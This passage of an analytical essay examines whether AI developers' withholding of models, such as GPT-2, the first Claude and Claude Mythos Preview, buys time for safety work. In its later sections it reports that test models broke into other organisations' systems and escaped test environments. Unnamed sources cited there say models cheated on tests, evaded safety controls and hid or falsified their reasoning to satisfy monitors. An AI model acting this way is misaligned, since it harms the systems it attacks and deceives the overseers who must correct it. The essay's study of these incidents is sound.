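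OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. It says senior researchers still lead the work on cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement, and all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The change is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI did less safety work, although dividing the work by subject could make it harder to see how the risks combine.

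A company that is about to sell shares has reason to show fast growth and low costs even if its nearest rival is far behind. But the effects of commercial pressure and rivalry are hard to separate, because a company that loses its lead can also lose customers and investors. It would help to know whether a developer with a long lead and strong commercial pressure still cuts its safety tests short. If it does, a longer lead would not solve the problem.

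OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had a larger lead, as the argument for secrecy would predict. But six months before GPT-4's release in March 2023, ChatGPT did not yet exist, and OpenAI had far fewer customers waiting for a new product. By April 2025 it had a smaller lead and much more revenue to protect, and either change could have shortened the tests.

Automation could also have shortened the tests without making them worse. To find out, outsiders would need to compare the number of serious faults testers caught before each release with the number users or researchers found afterwards. If a few days of automated tests are as good as the older, longer tests, the share of faults found after release should not have risen. The Hugging Face incident does not show whether it did, because it happened during a test. It is better evidence of weak security around the tests than of a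 hurried decision to release a model.

Government pressure changed direction during 2026. Anthropic cited Washington's focus on competitiveness as one reason for rewriting its policy in February. By 3 September, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) was calling the recent incidents "a warning shot". OpenAI had already announced its pause, so neither this statement nor the Accord can have caused it. The company may still have expected stricter laws if it did nothing. Anthropic signed the Accord at the end of September, although OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic's best public model on many measures earlier that month.

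## Cases in which AI developers held back

Developers have sometimes withheld a model or method they could have published. These cases help test the argument for secrecy, which assumes that withholding delays rivals and that the developer uses the extra time for safety.

### From GPT-2 to DeepMind's publication rules

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model in November.

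Others copied GPT-2 before then. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, said he had built a copy and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published a copy they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had described its method in a paper, so holding back the model delayed public copies by only about six months.

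OpenAI seems to have used the time well. It gave several universities early access to study misuse and built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* notes that the original concern turned out to be overblown. Because there was apparently little harm to prevent, the case is weak evidence on whether a staged release can prevent it.

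Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but did not release or announce it. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published a year later, explains that the company used the model for safety research and did not want to speed up AI progress by showing what such a model could do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic began offering Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Even then, only approved users could access it, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

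The rush that followed ChatGPT might have begun a few months earlier if Anthropic had not stayed silent. Its silence could not prevent the rush, because OpenAI was working on the same kind of product, and it meant giving up the chance to be first in a huge market. In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to criticise and correct its own answers using written principles. This is some evidence that the company used the time for safety research, although it might have done the same research with a product on sale.

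When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it sold access to the model but kept its methods secret. The technical report omitted the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that safety would matter more later.

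Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released about a year after GPT-4, was the first model from another company that many users considered as good. Outsiders can't tell how much of that lead came from secrecy and how much from OpenAI's computing power and experience. OpenAI had finished its six months of safety tests before it sold GPT-4, so keeping the methods secret afterwards did not give it more time for those tests.

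In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, apparently for mainly commercial reasons. Current and former researchers described a stricter review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. They also said that the company had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look bad next to GPT-4. A six-month delay is useful when followers are often only four to seven months behind, but there is no sign that the company set the time aside for safety work. Rules that protect a product can also suppress results that would help outsiders judge how safe it is.

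### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is much better documented. The company had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break in. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

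Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous output. Meanwhile, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source software groups.

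Anthropic also kept quiet about most of the flaws. For many unfixed ones, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a description of the flaw. Readers can't work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, they can check that the two match and so confirm what the company knew in April. Szilard's 1939 plan would have protected physicists' claims to a discovery in a similar way.

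It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that some analysts dismissed limited releases of this kind as marketing. Anthropic did gain publicity, but the danger was real, since software maintainers have confirmed and fixed many of the flaws.

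### What the announcement gave away

Mythos Preview was a public breakthrough even though the public could not use it, because rivals learned from the announcement and test scores what was possible, though not how Anthropic had trained the model. Graham thought the company had to speak publicly because the people who defend software needed to know what was coming. He expected other developers to release similar models in six to 18 months.

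OpenAI nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview within a month of its announcement. OpenAI was already finishing a similar model on the day of the announcement, so Anthropic's news had not prompted the work. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had succeeded in three. Axios concluded in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

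But the institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later showed that the version Anthropic gave to its partners did considerably better.

| Model | Who could use it | Result on the network test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic and selected testers | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts |
| Mythos Preview, April version | About 50 organisations | 6 in 10 |
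| GPT-5.5 | The public, with strict safeguards | 2 in 10, and 3 in 10 in later results |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Anyone, with open weights | 11 of the 32 steps on average |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Anyone, once Moonshot released the weights | 1 in 10 |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It put the April version of Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. OpenAI was therefore probably still a few months behind, although the ranges overlap. Graham's forecast was too long, but by less than the first comparison suggested.

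OpenAI limited access differently, selling GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and giving vetted defenders a version with fewer. Epoch AI mentions sceptics who pointed out that the launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence that a company can sell a model of this kind without disaster, but GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits than the model Anthropic withheld.

Neither kind of restriction works on a model with open weights, because users can remove its safeguards. In June the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, which performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's withheld model, Mythos Preview, on narrow bug-finding tests, according to *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* (Sivesind, 2026). It did less well on broader tests. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched only closed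 models that were older than Mythos Preview. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated its overall ability as equal to that of a model OpenAI had released the previous December.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, and completed the network test once in ten attempts. It was still far behind on harder work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never managed to run arbitrary code on the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Defenders therefore had only about three months before an open-weights developer could offer a weak version of Mythos Preview's capabilities, and longer before anyone could offer the full version.

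There is no good evidence that the announcement sped up any of these models. It may have encouraged developers to train their next models for cyber work, but OpenAI's was nearly complete and the Chinese ones were probably well advanced.

Governments, by contrast, seem to have reacted strongly. By early May the White House had reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to the model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the model made the power and risks of AI undeniable and that many policymakers have become more open to action, though he is not a neutral judge of his own company's announcement. Still, the case fits Christiano's view that governments learn more from news about capabilities than close rivals do, since the rivals often know already.

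### What defenders gained

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, gives the first results. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a new version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with one of Anthropic's older models.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Mythos Preview had flagged about 6,200 flaws as serious in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Human experts had checked 1,752 and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. But only six weeks had passed since the announcement, so many repairs were probably under way.

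The number of open-source fixes was still low at the end of the summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws nearly five months after the launch. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but the list showed only 202 as fixed. Another Anthropic page put the number fixed at 421. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Claude rated 92% of the flaws as serious, but maintainers agreed on only 51%.

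VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The list also seems to leave out most of what the partners fixed in their own products, which was probably the larger benefit. But the security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), writing that hardly any of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

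Some of the benefit may not have required Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The project also brought a lot of new money to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Customers using a less capable, publicly available Claude model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code. If the warning and the money produced most of the benefit, Anthropic could have achieved much of it without a secret model.

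The speed of repairs also limits how much a head start helps. If volunteers can fix 100 serious flaws a month, a three-month head start lets them fix 300, whether AI has found 500 or 5,000. Paying for more maintainers could therefore help as much as delaying rivals for another month.

Anthropic spent part of the time on safeguards. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5. This model has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, so they also catch some harmless requests. Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, remained limited to selected users.

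Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for such a model. It may have been finishing those safeguards at the time, since it had planned to try new ones on a weaker model first. But GPT-5.5 was also on sale by then, and Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's previous best public models. Anthropic had both a safety reason and a commercial reason for releasing the model when it did, and outsiders can't tell which determined the timing.

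Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to release Astra broadly in September but restrict its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. A developer can apparently withhold one dangerous ability and still sell the rest of the model, so it gives up much less revenue by holding back.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

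A company can also withhold a model from outsiders while still using it internally. In August, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Staff used both models heavily for programming, work by AI agents and producing data. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, so Anthropic did not present this as a sacrifice for safety. The company also said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

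By November, Anthropic and OpenAI employees were discussing whether their companies should routinely hold back models for safety reasons. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

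The sources gave two main reasons. One was that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating, including by getting around safety controls. The other was that the strongest models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are unnamed, and outsiders can't examine the models. But the companies had already disclosed that models in tests had broken into other organisations' systems, and neither company denied the problem in its statement to Axios.

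OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security.

#### Faster research for the owner

A company that doesn't release a model can still use it to speed up its own research. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival and has a secret model that makes its research 25% faster. In a year it makes progress that would take the rival 15 months, so its lead grows to six months. If it had sold access to the model, the rival could have used it too, and might have trained its own model on the answers.

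The longer lead could give a careful leader more time for safety work, but the company has also reached its next, more dangerous model sooner, and its fast new research tool gives it an obvious reason to keep going. An AI analyst made a similar point to Axios about Model 2, predicting that Anthropic would probably reach artificial general intelligence first if others paused and it did not pause internally.

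#### Harm without a release

Keeping a model from the public prevents some kinds of harm much better than others. A criminal can't ask it for help with an attack unless someone steals it or gives the criminal access. But the model can still act against its developer's wishes during a test or while writing the company's code. In their model of hidden capabilities, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a system creates risk only once its developer deploys it, and the incidents of 2026 contradict this.

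Internal models may run with weaker protection than public ones. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, warned that companies often have not applied safeguards to models used internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test with safeguards switched off. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into other companies' systems. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months.

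Testers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards, because they can't measure what a model is able to do if it refuses every dangerous request. That does not justify a poorly guarded test environment, and it would not apply to ordinary work such as programming. If companies use their best models only internally for years, employees will probably rely on them for much more than tests, so an internal model could need safeguards nearly as strong as those of a public one.

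#### A lead that nobody can see

When a company keeps its models internal, others also can't see how far ahead it is. In the one-shot race models, not knowing rivals' progress can make developers more careful, but it can also lead them to race against a rival that doesn't exist. Anthropic's promise to delay is firmest when the company is clearly ahead, so rivals' internal models would weaken that promise.

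Governments face the same difficulty. Amodei's proposal would require outside tests of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and let the government block deployment of dangerous ones. If the law counted only public release as deployment, a company could avoid the block by using the model privately. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that, after the Axios story, Representative Greg Casar called for employees to speak directly to the public, and Senator Brian Schatz said that waiting until the next year to act was indefensible.

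A company could reduce this problem without releasing the model. It could tell governments and outside assessors what the model can do, and let them inspect how staff use it. It could also sell narrow products for science, mathematics or business that use the model without offering its full abilities, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes. Customers would get some of the benefit, but their results would also show rivals what was possible.

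### Secrets that leave no record

All of these cases are public because someone disclosed them, so they are a poor sample of the times developers held back. Anthropic revealed a year later that it had held back the first Claude, and it disclosed Model 2 in a report it chose to publish. DeepMind's own researchers revealed its publication rules. News of Mythos Preview got out before the announcement, and Gizmodo came to think the leak was a genuine accident.

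The known cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it is. Suppose developers hide ten training methods. Rivals find and publish six of them within a year, while the other four stay hidden. An observer who knows only about the six will conclude that secrets never last more than a year. Secrets can also take decades to surface. The British government did not acknowledge its cryptographers' early work on public-key cryptography until 1997.

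Companies' disclosures about their motives create the opposite bias. A company gains a reputation for responsibility by announcing that a model is too dangerous to release, but gains nothing by announcing that it kept a method secret for profit or used a secret lead to build something stronger. The public cases therefore probably overrepresent developers that used their time for safety.

Developers could leave better evidence without giving up their secrets. Anthropic's hashes already let it prove when it knew about a software flaw. A company could also hash its main test results and a log of its safety work, then publish the full documents two years later. Researchers could then compare the dates with rivals' dates to see how long each secret had lasted and what the company had done in the meantime. An outside assessor would have to check that the log was complete, because hashes would not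 stop a company from leaving out embarrassing work.
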